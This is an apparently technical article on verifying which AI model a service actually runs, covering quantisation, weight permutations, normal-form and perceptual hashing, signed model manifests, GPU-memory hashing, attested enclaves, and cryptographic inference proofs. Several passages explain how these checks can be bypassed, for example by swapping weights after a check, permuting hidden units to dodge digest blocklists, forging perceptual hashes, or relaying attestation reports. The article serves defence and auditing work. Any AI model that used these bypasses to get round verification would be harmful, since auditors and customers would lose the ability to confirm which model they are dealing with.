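A commitment to full-precision weights doesn't cover a quantised copy, because the copy has different bytes and usually computes a different function. "A quantised copy of the committed model" can also describe many different networks.

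Suppose a company stores matrix a of the toy network as whole numbers from −7 to 7 with a single scale. The largest entry is 2, so it sets the scale to 2/7. The entry 2 becomes 7, but the entry 1 becomes 3.5, which the software has to round:

| Method | Entry 1 becomes | Output for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One scale, 3.5 rounded up | 8/7 | about (3.14, 2) |
| One scale, 3.5 rounded down | 6/7 | about (2.86, 2) |
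| A separate scale for each row | 1 | (3, 2) |

All three copies come from the same committed weights. To specify one of them, the developer can also commit to the conversion program. Anyone who has the original weights can then repeat the conversion and compute the digest of the result. This works only if the conversion is deterministic. Some quantisation methods run sample text through the model to decide how to round each weight. With these methods, the developer must also commit to the text, and differences in the order of additions can still change the quantised weights.

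Publishing a separate digest for each approved copy is simpler. Customers then know exactly which file to expect, although the digest doesn't prove that the copy came from the original. The laboratory should test the copy itself.

The same applies to a change of number format. Du and colleagues point out that websites that distribute models often offer one file, which each server converts to the format it uses. Two companies can therefore both confirm the published digest, then run the model in different formats, one in bfloat16 and the other in float16, and give different answers to most prompts.

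### Reordered and rescaled networks

Networks with different digests can also compute the same function. In the toy network, multiplying a by x produces two intermediate numbers, known as hidden units. Swapping them means swapping the rows of a and the columns of b:

a′ has the rows (0, 2) and (1, 0), and b′ has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 0).

For x = (1, 1), a′·x is (2, 1) instead of (1, 2). ReLU leaves this unchanged, and multiplying by b′ gives (2 + 1, 2) = (3, 2), the same output as before. The outputs also match for every other input, because the new network adds the same numbers in a different order. However, the weights have different bytes, so the digest changes.

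A layer with n hidden units has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orderings. If no two units are identical, each ordering gives a different file. Ten units have 3,628,800 orderings, and the number of orderings for 4,096 units has 13,020 digits.

A developer can also rescale a hidden unit without changing the output, by multiplying its row of a by a positive number c and dividing its column of b by c. This works because ReLU(c·t) = c·ReLU(t). With c = 2 for the first unit, the rows of a are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the rows of b are (0.5, 1) and (0, 1). For the input (1, 1), the outputs are still 0.5·2 + 1·2 = 3 and 0·2 + 1·2 = 2.

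If c is a power of two, the change affects only the exponents, so it is exact even in floating-point arithmetic unless a number becomes too large or too small for the format. Other values of c cause rounding. With c = 41, the new entry of b should be 1/41, which float32 can't store exactly, so the first output for x = (1, 0) is 0.99999994 instead of 1.

This rescaling fails for the smoother functions that many language models use instead of ReLU, but other weights in those models can be rescaled without changing the output. An attention layer calculates its scores by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. In a standard layer without extra normalisation or bias terms, doubling the query weights and halving the key weights leaves every score unchanged.

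Someone can use any of these changes to get around a list of banned digests, and the model will work as well as before. An honest company can also make them by accident, for example if its software reorders hidden units to run faster.

### Hashing a normal form

An encoder could try to undo such changes before hashing. It would convert every network to a normal form, so that all reordered and rescaled versions end up with the same bytes. For networks like the toy network, it could work in two steps:

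1. For each hidden unit, multiply its row of a by the power of two that brings the largest entry, ignoring signs, to at least 1 and below 2. Divide the matching column of b by the same number.
2. Sort the rows of a by a fixed rule, and put the columns of b in the same order.

In the toy network, the first row of a is already in range. The second row, (0, 2), becomes (0, 1), and the second column of b doubles to (2, 2). If the encoder sorts from small to large, (0, 1) comes before (1, 0). In the normal form, a therefore has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and b has the rows (2, 1) and (2, 0). The normal form's output for (1, 1) is (3, 2). The swapped network and the one rescaled by 2 have the same normal form.

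Hashing a normal form that reorders hidden units can break the binding property, because it also reorders floating-point additions, which can change the output. Suppose a network has one input and three hidden units, each of which passes the input on unchanged. The final layer multiplies them by 10^8, −10^8 and 1 in one version, and by 10^8, 1 and −10^8 in another. In float32, adding from left to right, the first version outputs 1 for an input of 1, while the second outputs 0. Both have the same normal form, so a developer could open one digest to two networks with different outputs without finding a hash collision. To prevent this, the execution specification must require everyone to run the normal form itself.

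Rounding also limits what the encoder can recognise. The encoder can undo a scaling by 41 only approximately, because the division has already changed some of the last bits. Rounding the weights to hide these differences would also make it treat some networks that compute different functions as the same.

Sorting becomes difficult when two hidden units have identical incoming weights, because the encoder then has to compare their outgoing weights. In a deeper network, the order of those weights depends on the order of the units in the next layer, which the encoder may not have settled yet. In the worst case, this is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem. The encoder could instead merge such units by adding their outgoing weights, but this also changes the rounding.

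No efficient method is known for recognising every pair of equivalent networks. Networks with added constants can compute logical operations. For inputs of 0 and 1, "not x" is 1 − x, and "x and y" is ReLU(x + y − 1). Any logical formula can therefore be written as a network that outputs 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. If the formula has no solution, the network is equivalent on these inputs to one that always outputs 0. A fast encoder that gave all equivalent networks the same normal form could therefore be used to determine whether any given formula has a solution. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method for this exists.

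A normal form that covers only reorderings and scalings by powers of two can still be useful as a second identifier, though the ordinary digest should remain the main commitment. If a company's file fails the digest check but has the right normal form, the developer knows the difference is probably harmless.

### Perceptual hashes

Perceptual hashes, which give similar files similar values, help people find resized or compressed copies of an image. A simple version for models could have 64 bits. For each bit, the designer picks a list of random numbers, one per weight. The software multiplies each weight by its random number, adds up the results and records whether the total is positive. Rounding the weights barely changes the totals, so most bits stay the same.

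A hash that ignores small changes to a model cannot be binding, because anyone can make a slightly edited copy in seconds that has the same hash as the original.

The two models may behave very differently. Doubling every weight in the toy network doubles all 64 totals, so every bit stays the same, but the output for (1, 1) changes from (3, 2) to (12, 8). An attacker can also start with a tampered model and adjust its weights until all 64 totals have the right sign. In a model with billions of weights, this takes only a tiny change to each weight.

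A perceptual hash of the weights also fails to recognise some equivalent models. Swapping the toy network's hidden units turns the list of weights in a and b from 1, 0, 0, 2, 1, 1, 0, 1 into 0, 2, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. On average, about 42 per cent of the hash's bits would change, almost as many as the 50 per cent expected for unrelated lists. Hashing the normal form instead would help with reordering, but a small change to one weight could then change the sort order, and therefore many of the bits.

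Another approach is to record the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts and compare them. Reordering and rescaling don't affect this comparison, but it has the same weaknesses as other tests based only on outputs. Both methods are better suited to finding likely relatives of a model, such as a leaked copy that somebody has fine-tuned, than to showing that two models are the same.

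## Linking a commitment to the model that runs

A published digest constrains nobody until something compares it with the model in use. A company could publish the correct digest of the toy network and then run a version without the ReLU. The digest would still be correct, and customers would notice nothing. Somebody has to make the comparison, and the methods for doing so differ mainly in whom a customer on the internet has to trust:

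| Method | Who or what compares the model with the commitment | Whom the customer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed list of files | Whoever loads the model | The hosting company |
| Hash in GPU memory | The hosting company's server | The hosting company |
| Attested hardware | The operating system in an isolated machine | The chip maker and the authors of the attested software |
| Proof about the computation | The customer's computer | Whoever computed the commitment and set up the proof system |

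### Signed lists of files

A developer can list a model's files with their digests and sign the list. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, adopted a standard format for this in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that stays separate from the model, so developers can sign a model without repackaging it. The file contains the list of digests, an optional section for notes, and a digital signature over the whole list. The listed files can include weights, configuration, tokenizers and datasets in any format.

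Signing the whole list prevents an attacker from combining files from two signed versions of a model. The list also has to include each file's path, since otherwise someone could swap two file names unnoticed.

The verifier should also reject files that aren't on the list. Hugging Face's software, for example, loads a safetensors file instead of a pickle file if a folder has both. If the developer signed a folder with only a pickle file, an attacker could add a safetensors file with different weights. Every listed file would still match its digest, but the software would load the attacker's weights.

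The signer decides which files to include. If a developer signs only the weights, a changed chat template will pass the check. The list of files also doesn't specify the GPU, the kernels or the sampling rule. A developer could put these in the notes, but when Maruseac and colleagues introduced the format, they said support for custom notes was still to come.

The format also lets the signer choose between a company's own certificates, self-signed certificates, plain keys and "keyless" signing through Sigstore, a free signing service. Anyone can create a self-signed certificate in any name, so it is useful only to a verifier who already knows the key.

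Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains the keyless method. The developer, or the program that runs the training, proves its identity through an existing account. Sigstore then issues a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model, and records the certificate and signature in a public log. Verifiers can check the signature after the certificate expires because the log shows when the model was signed. The log also helps a company notice if an insider signs a model in its name, although it doesn't prevent this.

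OpenSSF recommends checking a model's signature when the model reaches a model-sharing site, when a company deploys it, and when a developer builds another model from it. Users who download a model can check the signature themselves or rely on the site's check. Customers of an online service don't have the files, so they have to trust the company's word that it checked.

### Hashing the weights in GPU memory

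Gan and Ghodsi cite the case of an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance as a reason to check a model every time before use. Such frequent checks are practical only if they are fast. Their system, Sentry, hashes the weights once they are in the GPU's memory. Some servers copy models straight from storage to the GPU, and they would lose this shortcut if the main processor had to do the check.

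Sentry's largest speedup over the main processor was 269 times, for hashing GPT2-XL with SHA-3 on a workstation card. The smallest speedup from hashing the tensors in place was 11 times, for the smaller model GPT-2 with SHA-256. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, hashing GPT2-XL with SHA-256 was 52 times as fast as on the main processor. Signing a single digest took another 9 milliseconds. GPT2-XL was the largest model tested, so the results don't show how the method performs on a model spread over many GPUs.

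Four types of GPU computed identical digests. Hashing uses only whole-number operations, so it avoids the rounding differences that make a model's output vary between those GPUs.

Gan and Ghodsi assume that an attacker can alter the model on its way to the user, on the sharing site or on the user's disk. They also assume that the user who runs the check is honest. Sentry can therefore protect a hosting company from a tampered model, but it can't protect customers from a dishonest hosting company, which could skip the check.

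### Changes between the check and the use

A correct check can still miss a later substitution. Suppose a server hashes the toy network's file at 9:00 and the digest matches. At 9:01, someone with access to the disk overwrites b with the numbers from z. At 9:02, the server loads the file and starts answering questions. For the input (1, 1), it now outputs (3, 6) instead of (3, 2), though its records show a successful check.

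Cloud companies run many customers' systems on one computer under a control program called a hypervisor. A malicious hypervisor can alter the disk between the check and the loading, so the attacker doesn't need access to the server's own software.

Hashing the copy in GPU memory removes this interval, because the GPU uses that copy. But software with access to the memory can still change the weights later. Repeating the hash every minute would catch a lasting change but miss one that somebody reverses before the next hash. A dishonest company could also keep two models in memory, hash the genuine one and answer questions with the other.

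### Attested hardware

Customers don't have to rely on the company's honesty if the hardware restricts what the company can do. A secure enclave is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer and from its owner. When the enclave starts, the processor hashes its initial software and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip maker, producing an attestation report.

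Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts language models in enclaves, points out that this measurement alone doesn't cover the weights, because the enclave loads them from disk after it starts, when the processor has already taken the measurement. Tinfoil's system, Modelwrap, therefore makes the measurement cover both the Merkle root of the weights and the software that checks every disk read against that root.

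It works as follows:

1. Modelwrap downloads a specific version of a model from Hugging Face, compares the files with Hugging Face's checksums, and puts them into a read-only disk image with a standard folder layout.
2. It cuts the image into blocks of 4 kilobytes, builds a Merkle tree over them and publishes the root.
3. The enclave receives the root as a start-up setting of its operating system. The processor's measurement covers these settings, so a different root produces a different report.
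4. Whenever the model-serving program reads a block, a part of Linux called dm-verity hashes the block and follows the tree up to the root. If the result doesn't match, the program receives an error instead of the data.

dm-verity checks the data as the program receives it, so altering the disk after an earlier check achieves nothing. The serving program needs no changes. Android phones have used the same mechanism since 2013 to detect changes to their system software.

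Each 4-kilobyte block of the tree can hold 128 digests of 32 bytes, so the tree adds about 1/128, or 0.8 per cent, to the size of the image. Tinfoil, measuring its own product, reports that it built the image and tree for a 554 GB model in 13 minutes and 25 seconds, and that loading a model from a fast drive takes about 80 per cent longer with the checks. It reports that answering questions takes no longer, because dm-verity is not used once the weights are in GPU memory.

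From that point on, the customer relies on the isolation of the enclave and the GPU, and on the attested software not to change the weights. Somebody has to read that software, because an attestation report identifies a program but doesn't show that it is free of errors. If the software accepted new weights over the network, for example, the report would still be genuine. The customer also has to trust the chip maker. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves, and anyone who obtained a signing key could forge reports.

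The attestation report is useful only if the customer's software verifies the signature, compares the measurement with the expected one, and confirms that its encrypted connection ends inside the enclave the report describes. Without this last check, a company could forward a genuine report from one machine while another machine answers the questions.

For a public model, anyone can run Modelwrap on the same files and compare the root. A company with private weights can build the image itself and publish only the root. Its customers can then tell that they get the same model every day, but not which model it is. The company can also encrypt the disk and give the key only to an enclave with the right report, which keeps the weights secret from Tinfoil too.

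### Checking a proof about secret weights

Cryptographic proofs need no special hardware. Suppose a company publishes a commitment C to its weights and an architecture A. For each question x, it returns an answer y together with a proof of this statement:

there are weights W such that W opens C, and A with the weights W turns x into y.

The customer knows A, C, x and y but never sees W. A proof that reveals nothing about W beyond the truth of the statement is called a zero-knowledge proof.

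Without C, the statement would be almost worthless. Suppose a company wants the toy network to output (7, 7) for the input (1, 1). It can keep a and choose a matrix b whose rows are both (7, 0). Weights that give this output therefore exist, and the company could prove that they do. With C in the statement, the company has to use the weights it committed to earlier.

The architecture A must also be part of the statement. If the company could choose the architecture for each question, it could run the committed matrices with or without the ReLU. For the input (1, −1), it could then prove either (1, 0) or (−1, −2) as the output. Proof systems usually build the architecture into the program that checks the proof, so customers need to know that their checking program was made for the right architecture. For instance, the developer could publish the program's digest together with C.

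### Commitments to vectors and polynomials

A verifier who never sees W needs a way to test it through the commitment. A vector commitment, most commonly a Merkle tree, fixes a list of numbers and lets the committer open any position separately. If the committer opens only a few random positions, the verifier can easily miss a change to one weight, as with random checks of a server's copy.

A polynomial commitment makes small changes visible almost everywhere. The developer turns each matrix into a polynomial that takes the values of the matrix's entries at certain points. For matrix b of the toy network, with rows and columns numbered 0 and 1, the polynomial is

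B(r, s) = 1 − r + r·s

so that B(0, 0) = 1, B(0, 1) = 1, B(1, 0) = 0 and B(1, 1) = 1. The developer commits to B and can later open it at any point, including points that match no entry, such as B(5, 3) = 11.

If someone changes the bottom left entry of b from 0 to 1, the polynomial becomes 1 everywhere, so it agrees with B only where r = 0 or s = 1. Real systems choose r and s from about 2^255 possible values, so checking a random point will almost certainly reveal the change.

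The verifier can use this to check a matrix multiplication without having the matrix. For x = (1, 1), the toy network's ReLU outputs h = (1, 2), and multiplying b by h gives y = (3, 2). The polynomials for these two lists are H(t) = 1 + t and Y(r) = 3 − r. If the multiplication is correct, then for every r

Y(r) = B(r, 0)·H(0) + B(r, 1)·H(1).

Assume for now that the verifier knows h and y. The check has three steps:

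1. The verifier picks a random r, say 5, and calculates Y(5) = −2.
2. The company sends the polynomial g(t) = B(5, t)·H(t) = 5t² + t − 4. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = −4 + 2 = −2.
3. The verifier picks a random t, say 3, and calculates g(3) = 44. The company opens B(5, 3) = 11. The verifier calculates H(3) = 4 and checks that 11·4 = 44.

Suppose the company claims that y is (3, 3). Then Y(5) is 3, so the company has to send a false polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. A false polynomial of degree 2 agrees with the true g at most two values of t, so step 3 almost certainly fails.

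This procedure, called sum-check, takes about log₂ n rounds for a matrix with n columns, and the verifier needs only one opened value from the matrix. The GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, applies sum-check layer by layer, from the output back to the input.

A company can prove that 11 is the right value of B(5, 3) by using the identity

B(u, v) − 11 = (u − 5)·(v − 1) + (v − 3)·5.

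At u = 5 and v = 3, the right side is zero, so the left side must be zero too. For a false value such as 12, the left side would be −1, and replacing the factors v − 1 and 5 with others could not make the two sides equal. In the KZG scheme, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, the verifier tests the identity at a single secret point, using public parameters that hide it. As with Verkle trees, anyone who kept the secret from the set-up could prove false values.

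*Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of KZG for polynomials with many variables. An opening takes 32 bytes plus 48 bytes per variable, or 992 bytes for a matrix with about a million entries (20 variables).

Each opened value reveals something about the weights. B has four unknown entries, so four openings at suitable points are enough to calculate all of them. A zero-knowledge version avoids this leak by having the company send salted commitments to its answers instead of the answers, and prove that the hidden numbers satisfy the verifier's equations.

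### Numbers as field elements

These proofs use a finite field, which consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with arithmetic that wraps around at p. The developer has to convert the weights into field elements before committing to them, which again raises the question of whether the encoding is injective.

The conversion starts with fixed-point rounding. Liang and colleagues multiply each weight by a scale and round the result to the nearest whole number. Their main experiments use a scale of 2^20, or 1,048,576, which turns the toy network's 2 into 2,097,152. The weights 0.1 and 0.1000001 both become 104,858, so two different floating-point models can have the same commitment. This is safe only if the laboratory tests the rounded model and the service runs that same model. After eight layers, the rounded version of one small model differed from the original by at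 most about 0.014 per cent.

Negative numbers can also cause ambiguity. In a field with p = 101, −1 and 100 are both represented as 100. Developers avoid this by allowing only numbers with absolute value below p/2, here −50 to 50. The limit must also cover intermediate results, since 60 + 60 gives 19 in this field. Liang and colleagues use a field with p of about 2^255 and check that no sum reaches p/2. In their tests of the small model, the largest sum took 46 bits at the scale of 2^20 and 54 bits at a finer scale of 2^24.

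More than one byte string can also encode the same field element. In the field that Liang and colleagues use, p is a little under half of 2^256. If a program stores elements in 32 bytes and accepts numbers of p or greater, every element has two or three representations. The program should therefore reject any number that is p or greater.

The polynomial for a matrix requires the numbers of rows and columns to be powers of two, so the developer pads the matrix with zeros where needed. As with padded hash inputs, matrices of different sizes could then have the same commitment, so Liang and colleagues include the original dimensions and the padding rule in the model's identifier.

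The rounding after each multiplication needs an exact rule too. With a scale of 10, the numbers 1.5 and 2.5 become 15 and 25. Their product is 375, which the program has to divide by 10 to return to the original scale. The company supplies a quotient Q and a remainder R such that

375 = 10·Q + R.

Both Q = 37 with R = 5 and Q = 38 with R = −5 satisfy the equation. If the rule allowed both, the company could choose between 3.7 and 3.8 at every such tie. Liang and colleagues require ties to round away from zero, so only Q = 38 is valid.

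### A registered model identifier

In Liang and colleagues' protocol, a trusted registrar makes sure the commitment is well formed. The developer gives the registrar the architecture and fixed-point weights. The registrar checks the declared structure and the size of the numbers, recomputes the commitments, and signs the registration only if every byte matches what the developer submitted. The resulting identifier covers the weights, the dimensions, the rounding and padding rules, and the public parameters of the KZG scheme.

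The registrar's signature also links the polynomial commitments used in the proof to the SHA-256 digest by which customers may know the model's file. Comparing the two values doesn't show whether they belong to the same model, but the registrar computes the commitments from a file with a known digest. Proving the link without a registrar would mean proving the SHA-256 calculation itself, which takes roughly 25,000 simple equations for every 64 bytes, or more than five trillion for a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights.

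The weights in this protocol are public, and Liang and colleagues do not claim to keep the model or the input confidential. The customer can check an answer without storing the weights or repeating the matrix multiplications.

The method was tested on a type of language model in which most steps are polynomials. For one of the eight layers of the smaller model, with an input of eight tokens, producing a proof took 41 seconds. Checking the proof took 0.21 seconds, so at this size it was slower than running the layer again, which took 0.09 seconds. For all 12 layers of a larger model with about 124 million parameters, producing the proofs took 18 minutes, and the proofs and the numbers published with them came to about 38 megabytes.

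The proofs leave out the step that turns tokens into numbers, the correction values that replace non-polynomial operations, and the final choice of a token. A company could therefore prove every layer and still return a different word. In the full design, a separate worker does some of the heavier public calculations, and the customer has to trust that the worker and the company don't collude. The KZG set-up was experimental, and Liang and colleagues say a real service would need a properly supervised one.

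### Checking random paths

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol that takes much less computation and checks only part of the model's run. The architecture is public, and the customer has a Merkle root of the weights. The company runs the model, records every intermediate number and sends a Merkle root of this record with the answer. The customer's computer then picks a random output and traces a random path back to the input. At each step, the company opens one number, all the numbers that feed into it and the weights between them, and the customer's computer recalculates that number from its inputs and weights.

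For the toy network and x = (1, 1), an honest record contains (1, 2) after the ReLU and (3, 2) as the output. Suppose the company changes the output to (3, 3). Checking a path that starts at the first output shows no error, because 1·1 + 1·2 = 3. Checking one that starts at the second output does, because 0·1 + 1·2 = 2, not 3. Checking one random path therefore detects the change half the time.

In a layer with N numbers, one random path has at most a 1/N chance of catching a change to a single number. For N = 4,096, the customer would need about 12,000 paths for a 95 per cent chance of catching it. A company that runs a different model is much easier to catch, because most of its intermediate numbers are wrong. In experiments with an image classifier and the language model Llama-2-7B, the test always distinguished two models with clearly different behaviour, and several attempts to forge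 a record failed. It is not yet known whether the protocol can stop every kind of cheating with a language model.

The proofs in this version take milliseconds instead of minutes, which suits audits with many questions, but the company reveals some of the weights.

The protocol also assumes that somebody computed the commitment to the weights correctly at the end of training. Without a registrar or another check, a developer could train one model and commit to another, and every later proof would then be valid for the wrong model.

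### From the committed model to the tested one

All of these methods check whether a running model matches a commitment, but they don't show that anyone tested the committed model. A developer can give a laboratory one model to test and register another. An enclave or a proof will then confirm that customers get the registered model, even though the laboratory never tested it.

They don't show that the model is safe either, because a developer can commit to a model with a hidden harmful behaviour as easily as to any other. They also don't show where the model came from. Baser and colleagues note that checking a commitment doesn't establish a model's origin. A signature identifies the signer, who may have copied the weights from someone else. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, found that a valid proof for a declared architecture doesn't show that the company did as much computation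 as the architecture's size implies.

For a model with public weights, a public reference digest closes most of this gap. The original developer publishes the digest through a channel that customers trust, and laboratories evaluate files that match it. Customers compare it with the digest in the attestation report or proof, and anyone can repeat that comparison.

When the weights are secret, the laboratory has to link the commitment to the model it tests. It should hash the model on the machine that runs the tests instead of copying a digest from the developer. Its report should state the digest, the encoding and the execution specification next to the results. If outsiders could guess the model, the laboratory and the developer can use a salted commitment. The laboratory also has to compute the same kind of commitment that the service will use. For example, a customer who has only the SHA-256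 digest of a weights file can't recognise the root of a Modelwrap image.

If a developer lets a laboratory use a model only over the internet, the laboratory can ask for an attestation report or a proof with every answer during the tests and publish the commitment they contain. A customer who later sees the same commitment knows that the service uses the tested model, even though neither the customer nor the laboratory has seen the weights.

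Regulators have begun to ask for similar information. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, includes a documentation form with an entry for evidence of the model's authenticity. The examples given are a secure hash for models distributed as files and a web address for models offered as a service. The form doesn't specify a hash function or an encoding, so two developers could hash different parts of their models and both comply. A web address is much weaker evidence than a hash because a company can replace the model behind it without changing the address.
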